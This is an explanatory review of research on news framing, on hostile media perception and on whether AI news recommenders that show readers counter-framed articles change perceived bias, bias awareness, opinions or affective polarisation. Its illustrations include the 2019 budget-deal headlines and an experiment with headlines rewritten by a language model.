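# Does showing readers differently framed news make them notice bias, and does it change their opinions? The evidence and what it predicts for AI news recommenders

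## What is being asked and how it is measured

News framing means emphasizing some aspects of an event in a way that suggests how to judge it. Two accurate articles can leave readers with different ideas of what happened and who deserves credit or blame. Some researchers have therefore proposed that news recommenders, the software that chooses which articles a reader sees on a site or app, should offer a second article that frames the same event differently. Supporters hope that readers will then notice slant more easily, trust the news more, think harder about the issue and feel less hostile towards people on the other political side. These are separate effects, and one can occur without the others.

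### One budget deal, two headlines

Hamborg, Heinser and colleagues (2021), in *Newsalyze*, tried out a news display using coverage of the two-year budget deal that President Donald Trump and congressional leaders reached in July 2019. The deal also raised the debt ceiling, the legal limit on US government borrowing, until after the 2020 elections. One article had the headline "Trump, Congress Clinch Debt-Limit Deal After Tense Negotiations". Another had "Donald Trump and the G.O.P. [Republican Party] Confirm Their Fiscal Conservatism Was a Sham".

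Each headline has a frame. Robert Entman defined framing in 1993 as selecting some aspects of an event and making them more prominent, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy (reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*). In the "deal" headline, the problem is a standoff that the negotiators have solved. In the "sham" headline, the problem is public spending, the culprits are Republicans who had promised to restrain it, and the word "sham" is the moral judgement.

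The two headlines differ in more than wording. *Framing Theory*, an overview of the field, distinguishes emphasis frames, which highlight different considerations, from equivalency frames, which put logically identical content in different words. The classic equivalency experiments, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, described the outcomes of a deadly disease either as lives saved or as deaths. Emphasis frames are closer to real journalism, and they are what a recommender has to work with. But an experiment with real articles seldom isolates the frame, because the articles also differ in their facts, tone and length.

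For someone who has already read about the clinched deal, the "sham" article contains a counter-frame, which is a frame that supports the opposite judgement. The reverse is true for someone who read the "sham" article first. When the same reader sees both frames, together or in turn, they are called competing frames. One may be more persuasive than the other, so experimenters often run a pretest in which a separate group of people rates each frame's persuasiveness, known as frame strength.

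Framing differs from false reporting. A fact-checker could have corrected a false report that the talks had collapsed, but no fact-check can settle whether the compromise or the spending matters more. Hamborg, Spinde and colleagues (2021), in *How to Effectively Identify and Communicate Person-Targeting Media Bias in Daily News*, use the term "fake news" only for the extreme case in which the facts are invented. Framing also differs from selection, the choice of which stories to cover. An outlet that ignored the budget deal made a selection decision. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) defines framing as how an outlet builds a narrative once it has picked an event.

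Within an article, the boundary between selecting facts and framing them is less clear. Leaving out the cost of the deal is a selection of facts, but it also changes the frame. *NeuS* (2022), a paper on automatic news summaries, counts slanted selection of information as "informational" framing bias and sensational or misleading wording as "lexical" framing bias. *Unraveling Media Perspectives* (2025) puts omission in a separate category from labelling and word choice. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) groups word choice, straw men and false balance under framing, but not cherry-picking or gatekeeping. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a systematic review, notes that the definitions often overlap. Entman's definition counts leaving out an aspect of a story as framing, but not leaving out the whole story.

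### Four outcomes and the questions behind them

Perceived bias is how slanted a reader says an article, an outlet or the news as a whole is. Researchers have measured it with many questions besides the obvious one, "How biased is the article?" Spinde, Kreuter and colleagues collected 824 questions from 74 studies for *Do You Think It's Biased?* (2021) and reduced them to 48. They then asked 663 Americans to read one of 190 articles each and answer the questions on scales from −10 to 10. Readers of the same article agreed only modestly. Differences between articles accounted for about 20% of the variation in answers to "How biased is the article?" Readers agreed much more on whether the author supported or opposed the article's subject, with differences between articles accounting for 48% of the variation.

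Most of the variation in perceived bias therefore comes from the readers, or from noise. Readers' politics are one likely source. People with firm views tend to see even-handed coverage as slanted against them, an effect called hostile media perception, so two partisans can read the same balanced article and see opposite biases in it. A rating of perceived bias is a poor substitute for measuring the article's actual slant.

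Bias awareness is a reader's readiness and ability to notice and compare how articles frame an event. The *Newsalyze* researchers measured readiness by showing people an overview of the coverage and then asking "did you have the desire to compare and contrast articles", with answers from "not at all" to "very much". Ability is harder to test because it requires a task where some answers are better than others. In one attempt, they had readers pick the more biased of two articles. Other experimenters try to build this ability through inoculation, which means warning people about a persuasive technique, with a weakened example, before they encounter it. Because warned readers may start calling everything slanted, such studies also need to check discernment, the ability to tell slanted articles from neutral ones.

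Issue opinion is what a person thinks should be done or believed about the matter reported. A typical question would be "Do you support or oppose the budget agreement?", with answers from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". There is no correct answer to move people towards, so a reader who understands both frames and still supports the agreement has not failed.

Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with the feeling thermometer from the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of US voters. In the wording Fiorina reproduces in *What About Affective Polarization?*, a rating between 50 and 100 degrees means that "you feel favorable and warm toward the person", and a rating below 50 means that you do not. Researchers ask the same kind of question about the two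 parties and subtract one rating from the other. Someone who gives their own party 75 degrees and the other party 20 has a gap of 55. The gap would shrink to 45 if this person warmed to the other party by ten degrees, but also if they cooled towards their own by ten. The second change is not the one hoped for, so both ratings are worth looking at.

Writers sometimes move from claims about one of these outcomes to claims about another. Hamborg, Spinde and colleagues, citing earlier work, call awareness of media bias an effective way to reduce the harms of slanted coverage, including polarisation. Their own survey measured awareness but not polarisation. Greater awareness may reduce polarisation, but showing that it does requires separate evidence.

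### Why "reducing perceived bias" is ambiguous

Suppose someone has read the "deal" article and a recommender then shows them the "sham" article. They may now realise that the "deal" article kept the spending in the background, and rate it as more slanted than before. A plausible mechanism is that counter-frames invite uncertainty and scepticism, and encourage people to consciously examine the logic and evidence behind a frame (Rowling, Sheets and Jones, 2013).

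The outlet that published the "sham" article might meanwhile look less slanted if the reader expected a rant and found an argument with figures in it, or more slanted if the word "sham" confirms an old suspicion. One reader will conclude that the news as a whole covers every side, and another that every outlet has an angle. Surveys can get opposite results from the same people without contradiction if one asks about the article and another about the outlet or the news as a whole. Spinde and colleagues kept these judgments separate by dropping questions about outlets from their article questionnaire and asking about the media in general in a separate block.

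It is also unclear whether a higher or lower bias rating counts as an improvement. If the "deal" article really is slanted, a reader who rates it as more biased after seeing the alternative has become more accurate. *Newsalyze* treats media bias as relative, something readers can judge only by comparing coverage, and uses a rating from "very biased" to "very unbiased" as one of its measures of bias *awareness*. In a study of trust in the news, the same shift towards "very biased" would look like harm. A tool that raises bias awareness may therefore also raise perceived bias, and the goal of reducing perceived bias means little until someone specifies what readers should find less biased and whether they would be right to.

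### How a recommender chooses, and where AI enters

A news recommender collects recent articles and, in many designs, groups those about the same event. It then scores each article, often by predicting how likely the reader is to open it based on what they and similar readers opened before, and shows the highest-scoring articles. People tend to choose news that agrees with what they already think, a habit called selective exposure, so scores based on past clicks will tend to favor news they agree with. A recommender that shows differently framed news needs another criterion besides past clicks. Many readers will then see counter-attitudinal news, meaning news slanted against their own views.

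AI can be used at several points in this process, starting with the detection of frames. The *Newsalyze* system approximates frames by finding the person whom the articles mention most often, classifying each mention as positive, negative or neutral, and sorting the articles into those for, against and ambivalent about that person. A cruder method, sorting articles by the politics of the outlet, can mislead. The "sham" article came from a left-leaning outlet, yet Boehm (2019) warned in *Can the Freedom Caucus Convince Trump to Derail This Awful Budget Deal?*, published in the free-market magazine *Reason*, that the same deal could mean the death of fiscal conservatism. A system that looked only at outlets might present these articles as alternatives to each other, although their frames are close. Newer research, including *From Entity Mentions to Tone* and *Unraveling Media Perspectives*,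 uses large language models to analyse the text itself.

AI can also rank the articles, which determines whether the "sham" article appears beside the "deal" article, far below it or not at all. It can add labels, such as the "possibly contra" that the *Newsalyze* display put on the "sham" article. It can also rewrite the news, as the method in *NeuS* does by producing a single neutral summary from several slanted reports. Rewriting could have quite different effects from the other uses, because the reader of a neutral summary may perceive little bias but has no competing frames to compare.

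### How to read an effect size

Experimenters randomly assign some people to read a second article with a different frame, the counter-frame. The groups then resemble each other on average in age, politics and everything else, so any later difference between them comes from the article or from luck. We could learn little about the effect of a second article by comparing people who already read opposing outlets with people who do not, since the two groups differ in many other ways. The people who do not get the counter-frame are the control group, and what they read instead matters. If they read one article while the others read two, the groups differ in the amount of news as well as in its framing. Giving the control group two articles with the same frame avoids this problem.

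Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert their results into standard deviation (SD) effects, also written *d*. They divide the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. In an invented example, 200 people rate the "deal" article from −10 (not at all biased) to 10 (very biased). The 100 in the control group give it −1.0 on average, and the 100 who have also read the "sham" article give it 0.5. The difference is 1.5 points, so if the standard deviation is 6 points, the effect is 1.5 ÷ 6 = 0.25 SD.

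With an effect of that size, the two groups still overlap heavily. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read both articles gives a higher bias rating than about 60% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. With 100 people per group, the usual 95% margin of error is about 0.28 SD either way, so the true effect could be zero and the difference due to chance. With 1,000 per group, the margin shrinks to about 0.09 SD, and chance becomes a poor explanation.

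The effect size also depends on which standard deviation is used as the divisor. In the data of Spinde and colleagues, the standard deviation for "How biased is the article?" was 4.04. That figure measures the spread of article averages, each from three or four readers on average, and averages vary less than individual answers do. Dividing the 1.5 points by 4.04 would give 0.37 SD, which is larger than the result of dividing by the standard deviation of individual answers, even though the change in readers' minds is the same.

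A positive effect in this example means more perceived bias, which isn't necessarily good. Researchers call it backfire when opinions or feelings move in the opposite direction to the message. An average can hide backfire. If the "sham" article moved Democrats 0.25 SD against the deal and an equal number of Republicans 0.25 SD in favor of it, the average effect on opinion would be zero.

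## What theories of media effects predict

Psychologists, political scientists and marketing researchers have developed theories that apply to someone who reads the "deal" article and then the "sham" article. None of these researchers had news recommenders in mind. Most wanted to explain opinions, so their theories' predictions about perceived bias, or about feelings towards the other party, often have to be inferred from the mechanism. Some theories predict nothing about these outcomes.

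### How a frame changes an opinion

In an influential account of framing from 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman treat an opinion as a weighted average of considerations:

opinion = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is how good or bad the reader thinks the deal is in one respect. Each w is how much that respect counts, and the weights add up to 1. For example, a hypothetical reader gives the deal +6 for preventing a default and −8 for adding to the debt. After the "deal" article, the default might get a weight of 0.7 and the debt 0.3, which makes the opinion +1.8. After the "sham" article alone, the weights might be 0.4 and 0.6, which makes the opinion −2.4. The opinion differs because the weights differ, while the reader's two ratings stay the same.

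A frame can shift the weights only if the consideration it emphasizes is available, meaning that the reader already understands it. Someone who has never heard of the debt ceiling can't give it any weight. The consideration must also be accessible, meaning that it comes to mind, which takes little thought after recent or repeated exposure. Finally, the reader may ask whether the consideration is applicable, meaning relevant and strong enough to matter here. This takes effort, and many readers don't do it. Seeing opposing frames is one thing that prompts them to.

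Showing readers both articles should therefore make them more aware of bias, at least while they are comparing the two. If the frames are equally strong, readers' opinions should also settle near their own values. With equal weights, the invented reader ends up at −1.0, between the two framed opinions. Someone who cares more about default than debt would end up on the positive side. The theory doesn't predict that everyone moves to the middle, and it makes no prediction about affective polarisation.

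It also doesn't treat every shift in opinion as manipulation. Druckman (2001) reviewed earlier research and concluded that people mostly use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way, with isolated exceptions. If that is right, a reader who turns against the deal after reading the "sham" article may simply have been reminded of something they care about.

The prediction changes when one frame is weak. A reader who weighs the arguments may reject the weak frame and conclude that there are no better arguments for that side. The reader's opinion then moves further towards the strong frame than if they had seen that frame alone. Chong and Druckman call this a contrast effect and reported signs of it in their experiments. If the "deal" article leaves our reader at +1.8 and the recommender follows it with a weak attack on the deal, the reader might end up at +3. A recommender that picks counter-frames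 without considering their strength could therefore push readers away from the view it meant to present, and an editor who saw only that the site had shown "both sides" would miss this.

### The first frame or the latest

A reader who opens both articles in one sitting can compare them directly. Recommenders often show the second article hours or days later, and its effect then depends largely on how the reader forms judgements.

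Some people form an impression of the subject as they read, updating it as they go and forgetting most of the details behind it. Researchers call this "online" processing, though the term has nothing to do with the internet. Other people store bits of what they read and form a judgement only when somebody asks for one, based on what they can remember at the time.

If readers judge from memory, the latest frame should have the most influence because it is freshest in their minds. A "sham" article on Thursday would largely replace the effect of a "deal" article on Monday. If readers judge as they read, the first frame should have the most influence, but only if the early impression affects how they receive later articles or is hard to shift. Otherwise, a running impression that gave each article equal weight would end up between the two frames.

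Some older experiments support that assumption. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews studies in which people gave too much weight to what they learned first about a person or a criminal case. Time pressure increased this effect. Telling people that they would have to justify their judgement to others reduced it, but only if they were told before they saw the information. Most people read news in a hurry and never have to justify what they make of it, so a later counter-frame may not easily undo the influence of the first article. A prompt to "consider how other outlets covered this" should also work better above the first article than below it.

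Neither account predicts anything specific about perceived bias, but both suggest a problem with measuring opinion only once, straight after reading. If readers judge from memory, an effect measured within minutes is weak evidence of what they will think a week later.

### When the reader already has a side

The reader described so far has values but no stake in either article, unlike someone who has defended the deal to friends or who votes for the party that the "sham" article attacks.

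Leon Festinger's *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957) proposed that people find inconsistency among their beliefs uncomfortable and try to get rid of it. Two beliefs are dissonant if, taken by themselves, one implies the opposite of the other, as with "my party restrains spending" and "my party has just passed an expensive deal". The discomfort grows with the importance of the beliefs and with the share of a person's other relevant beliefs that clash with them. People can reduce it by changing one of the beliefs or by adding new ones that help reconcile the two, such as "the alternative was default". They also avoid information that would increase the discomfort.

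That avoidance is the classic explanation of selective exposure, but the original theory expects it only from people with moderate dissonance, who also seek out agreeable information. People who feel little dissonance have no reason to avoid opposing news, and people who have yet to decide look at all sides and accept what they find. People whose dissonance is almost unbearable may even look for opposing information, because a little more dissonance would let them drop the troublesome belief. The theory predicts that undecided readers will open the "sham" article and that mildly uneasy supporters of the deal will not. Festinger conceded that most of the evidence on selective exposure was open to other causal explanations. Nearly fifty years later, Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, still called the status of selective exposure uncertain.

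In many experiments on counter-frames, researchers simply give people the article. Festinger thought that people given unwelcome information this way quickly defend themselves by misreading it or denying its validity. Calling an article biased is an easy way to deny its validity. Dissonance theory therefore predicts that readers will perceive more bias in the counter-article, whether or not it is more slanted than the one before it. This would be poor evidence of bias awareness, since readers may have looked less closely at the framing.

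These defences work best against information that people expect. According to Festinger, information has more impact when it comes from a source that people don't expect to contradict them. A Republican who supports the budget deal would be on guard against the left-leaning outlet's "sham" article, but less so against Boehm's similar complaint in the free-market magazine *Reason*. By the same reasoning, a label like *Newsalyze*'s "possibly contra" may reduce an article's influence by putting readers on guard.

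Dissonance theory is also one of the few theories here that directly imply something about affective polarisation. Someone who learns that others disagree can change their own mind, try to change the others' minds, or decide that the others are people whose opinions don't count. Festinger's examples of the last response include derogating opponents and attributing different motives to them. Hostility can therefore take the place of a change of opinion. A reader who dismisses the critics of the deal as hacks has less need to reconsider the deal, so a study that finds no change in opinion on the issue may have missed a change in hostility.

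### Does opposing news moderate or harden views?

Dissonance theory is compatible with either outcome and gives only rough guidance on which to expect. Motivated reasoning theory is meant to explain more specifically how people reach a conclusion after reading an unwelcome article.

Kunda distinguishes between accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, and directional goals, where they want a particular answer. People with directional goals search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and they accept it only if they can build a case that would convince a neutral observer. They feel objective because they don't notice that the search was one-sided. But a strong enough opposing argument can leave them unable to build that case, and then they have to accept the conclusion they didn't want. On this version of the theory, a strong counter-frame moderates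 opinion, while a weak one gives the reader an argument that is easy to refute.

Motivating people to be accurate does not always remove bias. In one experiment that Kunda describes, people who expected to justify their judgements were more likely to moderate a prediction because of irrelevant information. A conscientious reader could likewise moderate their opinion because a second article contained a lot of material, even if none of it was relevant.

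Taber and Lodge put more emphasis on emotion. They argue that political names and issues trigger likes and dislikes before a person has had time to think, and that these feelings influence the thinking that follows. They expected people to rate agreeable arguments as stronger, spend more effort attacking disagreeable ones and, given the choice, look for arguments on their own side. They predicted that opinions would therefore become more extreme even after people saw a balanced set of arguments. They expected this effect to be strongest among people with strong feelings and good political knowledge, because knowledge gives people more material for arguing against views they dislike.

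They tested this on 126 students in one study and 136 in another. The students stated their views on gun control or affirmative action, rated four arguments for and four against, and stated their views again. The researchers told them to be fair and to expect to explain the controversy to other students. The students with the strongest feelings and the most political knowledge still rated arguments on their own side as stronger. Opinions also became more extreme, especially in these groups.

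This is the best-known case for hardening, but it has weaknesses. Taber and Lodge themselves point out that many earlier attempts to find the effect had failed, and that a famous 1979 study of the death penalty had asked people whether their views had become more extreme instead of measuring them before and after. They blamed the failures partly on dull arguments, and took their own arguments from interest groups. A routine report on budget talks is closer to the dull kind. Their study also had no comparison group that gave its views on the same issue twice without reading arguments in between, so some of the change could have come from thinking about the issue or just answering again.

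A more basic problem with applying the result to recommenders is that a before-and-after study can show polarisation even when the opposing article moderated readers' opinions. Suppose a supportive article moves a reader 3 points towards the view they already hold, and an opposing article, which they heavily discount, moves them back 1. The reader ends 2 points more extreme, but would have ended 3 points more extreme without the opposing article. Compared with a second article in the original frame, a counter-frame hardens views only if it backfires, and giving opposing arguments too little weight does not by itself make them backfire.

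Unequal ratings may not be evidence of motivated reasoning. As Kunda recounts, critics in the 1970s argued that people could reach self-serving conclusions simply because these seemed more plausible given what they already believed. A reader who has good reason to fear a default will find the "sham" article less convincing, even without wanting either article to be right. Whatever the cause, the bias need not be automatic. Leeper and Slothuus (2014) argue that parties' influence on opinion depends on how motivated people are and how much effort they make, and reject the view that citizens filter everything through party loyalty. More effort should moderate readers' views if they want to be accurate and the opposing case is good, but it will help them find better objections if they want to win.

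### Why balance can look like bias

Motivated reasoning explains why a partisan might find the "sham" article slanted. It is harder to explain why partisans on both sides would object to the same balanced coverage, as supporters of Israel and of the Arab side did in a 1985 experiment on television news. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this hostile media perception, which have different implications for showing readers a second article.

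One possible reason partisans see bias is selective recall, meaning that they remember passages that hurt their side better than passages that help it. A supporter of the deal who read both articles would later remember the word "sham" and forget the paragraphs on what the negotiators achieved. If this is the cause, keeping both texts in view should help, and complaints of bias should grow over time.

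Another is selective categorisation, in which partisans classify neutral passages as hostile. A plain sentence about the size of the deficit looks like an attack to a supporter of the deal and a whitewash to an opponent. Keeping the texts in view wouldn't help much, because readers disagree about what the sentences mean. Labels from a neutral party might help, unless readers see those as hostile too.

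The third explanation is that partisans apply different standards. They may agree on which passages favor which side, but think the other side's arguments are wrong and don't deserve the space. These readers would see an added counter-frame as a fault in a site they had previously thought was fine.

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by asking partisans to mark each passage as favorable, unfavorable or neutral. If the two sides mark the passages differently while they can see the text, that suggests categorisation. If they mark the passages the same way but rate the bias differently, that suggests different standards. Differences that appear only after the text is removed suggest recall. All three explanations imply that committed readers may see more bias in a site that adds competing frames, but not that these readers have become better at noticing framing. None makes a direct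 prediction about issue opinion or affective polarisation.

### Does noticing a frame weaken it?

Much of the hope for bias-aware news depends on the idea that people who notice an article's bias will be less affected by it. Inoculation theory and the persuasion knowledge model both partly support this idea.

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. He studied beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. People had never had to defend these beliefs, so the beliefs were easy to weaken. The first part of McGuire's treatment, a threat, made people realise that someone could challenge the belief, which gave them a reason to prepare. The second part, an advance refutation, presented weakened versions of the opposing arguments and answered them. The treatment was also supposed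 to protect against arguments it hadn't covered, because people had learned to expect an attack and to come up with replies.

Showing readers an opposing frame does not by itself inoculate them. The "sham" article gives a supporter of the deal the opposing view at full strength, with no warning or refutation, so in McGuire's terms it is closer to the disease than to the vaccine. It could still pose a threat by showing the reader that their view is open to challenge, but the reader would have to come up with the counterarguments. To inoculate readers, a recommender would have to add something, such as a short note that gives a mild example of loaded wording and explains how it works. Later researchers have moved in this direction by warning people about persuasion techniques rather than about the arguments for a particular position.

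Even with such a note, inoculation theory predicts that readers will resist later persuasion, not that their opinions will become more moderate. Someone who already opposes the deal and learns to resist frames will go on opposing it. If the warning covers only the other side's techniques, it will protect partisans from the articles that the recommender is meant to get them to consider. The original theory also concerned beliefs that people had never heard attacked, and few political opinions are like that.

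Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model in marketing research in 1994. They argued that people gradually learn how others try to persuade them, and that recognising a tactic changes what it means to them. A shopper who realises that a compliment is part of a sales pitch stops hearing it as a compliment. Similarly, a reader who sees the word "sham" as an attempt to provoke anger stops taking it as a description of the deal. Perceived bias and bias awareness should then rise together. However, recognising a tactic takes some attention, and Friestad and Wright did not assume that it always leads to resistance, since people may think the tactic fair and go along with it.

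Comparison may also expose one article's tactics more than the other's. The word "sham" is easy to spot. It is much harder to notice that the "deal" article keeps the spending in the background, though this may influence readers more. A reader who compares the two could become more suspicious of the "sham" article without recognizing the slant in the "deal" article.

The framing account gives another reason to doubt that noticing bias is enough to change opinions. A frame influences readers largely by bringing a consideration to mind, and noticing the frame doesn't make that consideration false. For example, a debt default would do the same harm whatever the journalist's reasons for stressing it. If this account is right, noticing should weaken the effect of loaded words more than the effect of emphasis, and readers could become much more aware of bias with little change in opinion. Motivated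 reasoning also predicts that partisans will notice, and therefore discount, mainly the other side's frames.

In the table, we assume that the reader reads the counter-article, though dissonance theory gives some reason to doubt this. The last row shows where the theories disagree.

| Theory | Perceived bias | Bias awareness | Issue opinion | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing, equally strong frames | May rise for the first article | Rises during comparison | Settles near the reader's own values | No prediction |
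| Contrast effect, weak counter-frame | May rise for the weak article | Rises during comparison | Moves away from the counter-frame | No prediction |
| On-the-spot judgement | No prediction | No prediction | First frame wins | No prediction |
| Memory-based judgement | No prediction | No prediction | Latest frame wins, until the next one | No prediction |
| Dissonance | Rises for an article that threatens the reader's view | Little gain if the reader misreads or dismisses the article | Changes or holds, with more change if the source is unexpected | May rise if the reader derogates opponents |
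| Motivated reasoning | Rises for opposing articles | One-sided | Moderates if the counter-frame is strong; may harden among committed readers | No direct prediction |
| Hostile media perception | Rises among partisans, perhaps for the whole site | No gain | No direct prediction | No direct prediction |
| Inoculation, if the site adds a warning and refutation | Rises for articles that use the technique | Rises | Holds against later frames | No direct prediction |
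| Persuasion knowledge | Rises where the reader spots a tactic | Rises, mostly for obvious tactics | Frame loses pull if the reader objects to the tactic | No direct prediction |
| **Where they disagree** | Whether a rise reflects better judgement or self-defence | Whether readers examine both articles or only the opposing one | Whether noticing a frame weakens it; whether opposing news moderates or hardens views; whether the first or latest frame wins | Only dissonance theory makes a prediction, and it is a conditional one |

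## Experiments on perceived bias, including news rewritten by AI

An article may seem biased because of how it is written or because of who is reading it. Experimenters can test for the reader's influence by showing the same text to people with opposing politics and comparing their ratings. To test the effect of the text, they can show different versions of it to similar people.

### The same broadcast, opposite complaints

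In September 1982, militiamen killed civilians in two refugee camps in Lebanon, shortly after Israeli troops moved into West Beirut. American television journalists asked how much responsibility Israel bore. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students the same six news segments from this coverage, 36 minutes in total. Of the students, 68 called themselves pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed. They then rated the coverage from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in favor of Israel), with 5 meaning fair.

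The pro-Israeli students rated the coverage 2.9 on average, and the pro-Arab students rated it 6.7. Pro-Arab students also thought that 42% of the references to Israel were favorable and 26% unfavorable, while pro-Israeli students thought that 16% were favorable and 57% unfavorable. Each side expected the programs to turn neutral viewers against it.

The two sides still disagreed about whether the content was fair after the researchers adjusted statistically for how favorable each student thought it was. Different impressions of the content therefore did not explain the whole disagreement, and the two sides also seem to have applied different standards of fairness. Because the students answered after the tape had ended, it is unclear whether they had misremembered passages or had interpreted them differently from the start.

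Students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their own side (correlations of about 0.3 among pro-Israeli students and 0.4 among pro-Arab students). This suggests that better-informed readers may not complain less about bias. But knowledge was closely tied to emotional involvement, and the experiment could not fully separate the two.

The study also couldn't establish who was right. The neutral students' average rating of 3.8 was closer to the pro-Israeli students' average, which might suggest that the pro-Arab students misjudged the coverage. Yet the neutral students who knew most about the conflict gave ratings about midway between those of the two sides. At least one side was wrong about the direction of the bias, but no independent analysis was available to show how slanted the coverage was.

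Vallone and colleagues' earlier studies, of the 1980 presidential election, are less well known. Three days before the vote, they telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said the media had generally been fair. Of those who saw favoritism, 89% thought it went against their candidate. After the election, the researchers gave articles to supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, who showed no general tendency to see the articles as biased against their side. Few of these people felt strongly, and most no longer cared about the campaign. The researchers then looked for an issue that people felt more strongly about. A casual reader of a story about a budget deal may be more like the people in these early studies than like members of a student association on the Middle East.

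### How large the gap usually is

The test statistics from the Beirut experiment imply a gap of about 2.3 standard deviations between the two partisan groups. This is very large for this kind of research, and later studies have found much smaller gaps.

Hansen and Kim's 2011 meta-analysis pooled 34 studies of the hostile media effect and found an average correlation of 0.296 (95% confidence interval 0.223 to 0.367), equivalent to a gap of roughly 0.6 SD. The effect grew with people's involvement in the topic but also appeared when involvement was fairly low. Krismer's 2020 master's thesis, *The Hostile Media Effect*, criticised how Hansen and Kim weighted the studies. Hansen and Kim also mixed experiments, in which everyone sees the same article, with surveys about coverage in general, in which partisans may disagree because they have been watching different channels.

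Krismer repeated the analysis with a preregistered plan and stricter selection, including only experiments with a fixed text or broadcast and a scale on which people could report bias in either direction. The average gap across 46 results from 23 studies was 0.67 SD (confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93), almost the same as the earlier estimate. Four tests found no sign that unfavorable results had gone unpublished. Involvement no longer made a significant difference, but with so few studies the analysis could easily have missed a real one.

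With a gap of 0.67 SD, the average partisan on one side rates the coverage as more favorable to the opponents than about 75% of those opponents do. That is a substantial disagreement over one text, but a correlation of 0.296 means that the side people are on accounts for only about 9% of the variation in their ratings. In Spinde and colleagues' data, the article itself explained only about a fifth of the variation. The two figures come from different people and materials, but they suggest that much of the variation comes from differences between readers other than party, or from noise.

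### When the article really is slanted

The classic experiments used balanced news, but most of the news a recommender could offer as a counter-frame is slanted. In 2001 Gunther, Christen, Liebhart and Chia introduced the relative hostile media effect to describe how people see slanted coverage. Both sides see the slant in the same direction, but the side it hurts thinks it is stronger. For example, supporters and opponents of the budget deal might all agree that the "sham" article attacks the deal, but opponents might call it slightly critical while supporters call it grossly unfair.

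In Krismer's analysis, the gap in perceived bias between partisans did not differ significantly between neutral and slanted material. The relative form of the hostile media effect also fits the finding by Spinde and colleagues that readers agree much more on whose side an author takes than on how biased the article is. A site that wants readers to help sort articles would do better to ask which side an article takes than how biased it is.

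Some studies of perceived bias don't show whether people think the news is biased against their own side. Krismer points to a 2008 experiment by Coe and colleagues that used clips from Fox News, CNN and *The Daily Show*. Republicans and Democrats saw different amounts of bias in the clips, but viewers were not asked which side the bias favored. A viewer who called a clip "very biased" might have thought it favored their own party.

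### What the outlet's name adds

A second article usually carries a different outlet's name, and some readers may react to that name before they start reading. The cleanest way to measure this reaction is to show the same text under different outlet names. If conservatives see more bias in a report labelled MSNBC than in the same report labelled Fox News, the wording cannot explain the difference.

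Recent experiments on sources have had mixed results. *Does Tribe Trump Facts?* (Kaufhold, 2024) tested hostile media perception with Fox News and MSNBC on a national panel of 1,332 people, 40% of them Democrats and 40% Republicans. Partisans did not find the outlets hostile, but they did find the other side's content hostile. This suggests that perceived hostility depends more on the text, or on how partisans interpret it, than on the outlet. The study also confirms that hostile media perception occurs outside student samples.

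Information about the source can still matter when it is explicit. In three experiments, DuBosar, Hmielowski and Rasul (2025, *In Diversity We Trust?*) varied what people learned about the politics of an outlet's journalists. The last experiment used an invented outlet, the Independent News Network, and the effects on trust were the same as with a real name, according to PsyPost's *A newsroom's political makeup affects public trust, study finds*. People who trusted an outlet less because of its partisan newsroom also intended to avoid it. These experiments show that readers can trust a source less without any change in what it publishes. However, trust is not the same as perceived bias, and a breakdown of a newsroom's politics gives readers more information than a logo does.

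In 2004, Gunther and Schmitt proposed that readers worry more about slant when an article will reach many other people. They wanted to explain why partisans find support for their views in scientific studies but hostility in the mass media. Krismer found no significant effect of reach across the pooled experiments.

A recommender shows readers an outlet's name and its framing together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If an experimenter adds an MSNBC article to a conservative's page and ratings of bias rise, the name, the framing, or both could be the cause.

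### Softer words or a different frame

If much of the bias readers perceive comes from the readers themselves, editing the text may do little to reduce it. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested two kinds of editing on headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel. They took 20 recent opinion pieces, asked 121 conservatives how trustworthy the headlines were, and kept the ten rated least trustworthy. OpenAI's o3-mini model then rewrote each headline and the line of text beneath it.

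In their first study the model could only replace emotive words with milder ones. In the second it could rebuild the sentence, and its instructions were to lower the emotional intensity and write in a conservative style. In both cases it had to keep the facts and the criticism. One headline shows the difference:

- **Original:** "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate"
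- **Milder words:** "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate"
- **Reframed:** "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination"

The researchers recruited 179 Republicans for the first study and analysed the answers of 176. Each person saw all ten headlines, some in the original wording and the rest in the milder one. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each headline was trustworthy, that it told the whole story, and that they would be open to considering the perspective in the piece. At the end they rated each headline's bias against conservatives from 0 to 6.

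The milder words made no detectable difference to any of the four ratings. Perceived bias fell by 0.09 points and trustworthiness rose by 0.05, changes well within what chance could produce. The study was large enough to make this result informative, since the confidence interval for trustworthiness excludes a gain of more than 0.17 points on the seven-point scale.

In the second study, with 176 Republicans and 172 Democrats, Republicans rated the reframed headlines 0.34 scale points less biased, 0.37 points more trustworthy and 0.15 points more complete than the originals, and were about 0.3 points more open to considering the perspective. In the pretest, ratings of a single headline's trustworthiness had a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the gain in trustworthiness is roughly 0.2 standard deviations. That is a small effect, but a reasonable one for changing a dozen words.

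Democrats saw no more bias against liberals in the reframed headlines than in the originals, and trusted the reframed ones slightly more, by 0.16 points. If the reframing had backfired on average by enough to worry an editor, the experiment would probably have detected it. But these Democrats came from an online survey panel, and MSNBC's regular viewers might prefer the sharper originals.

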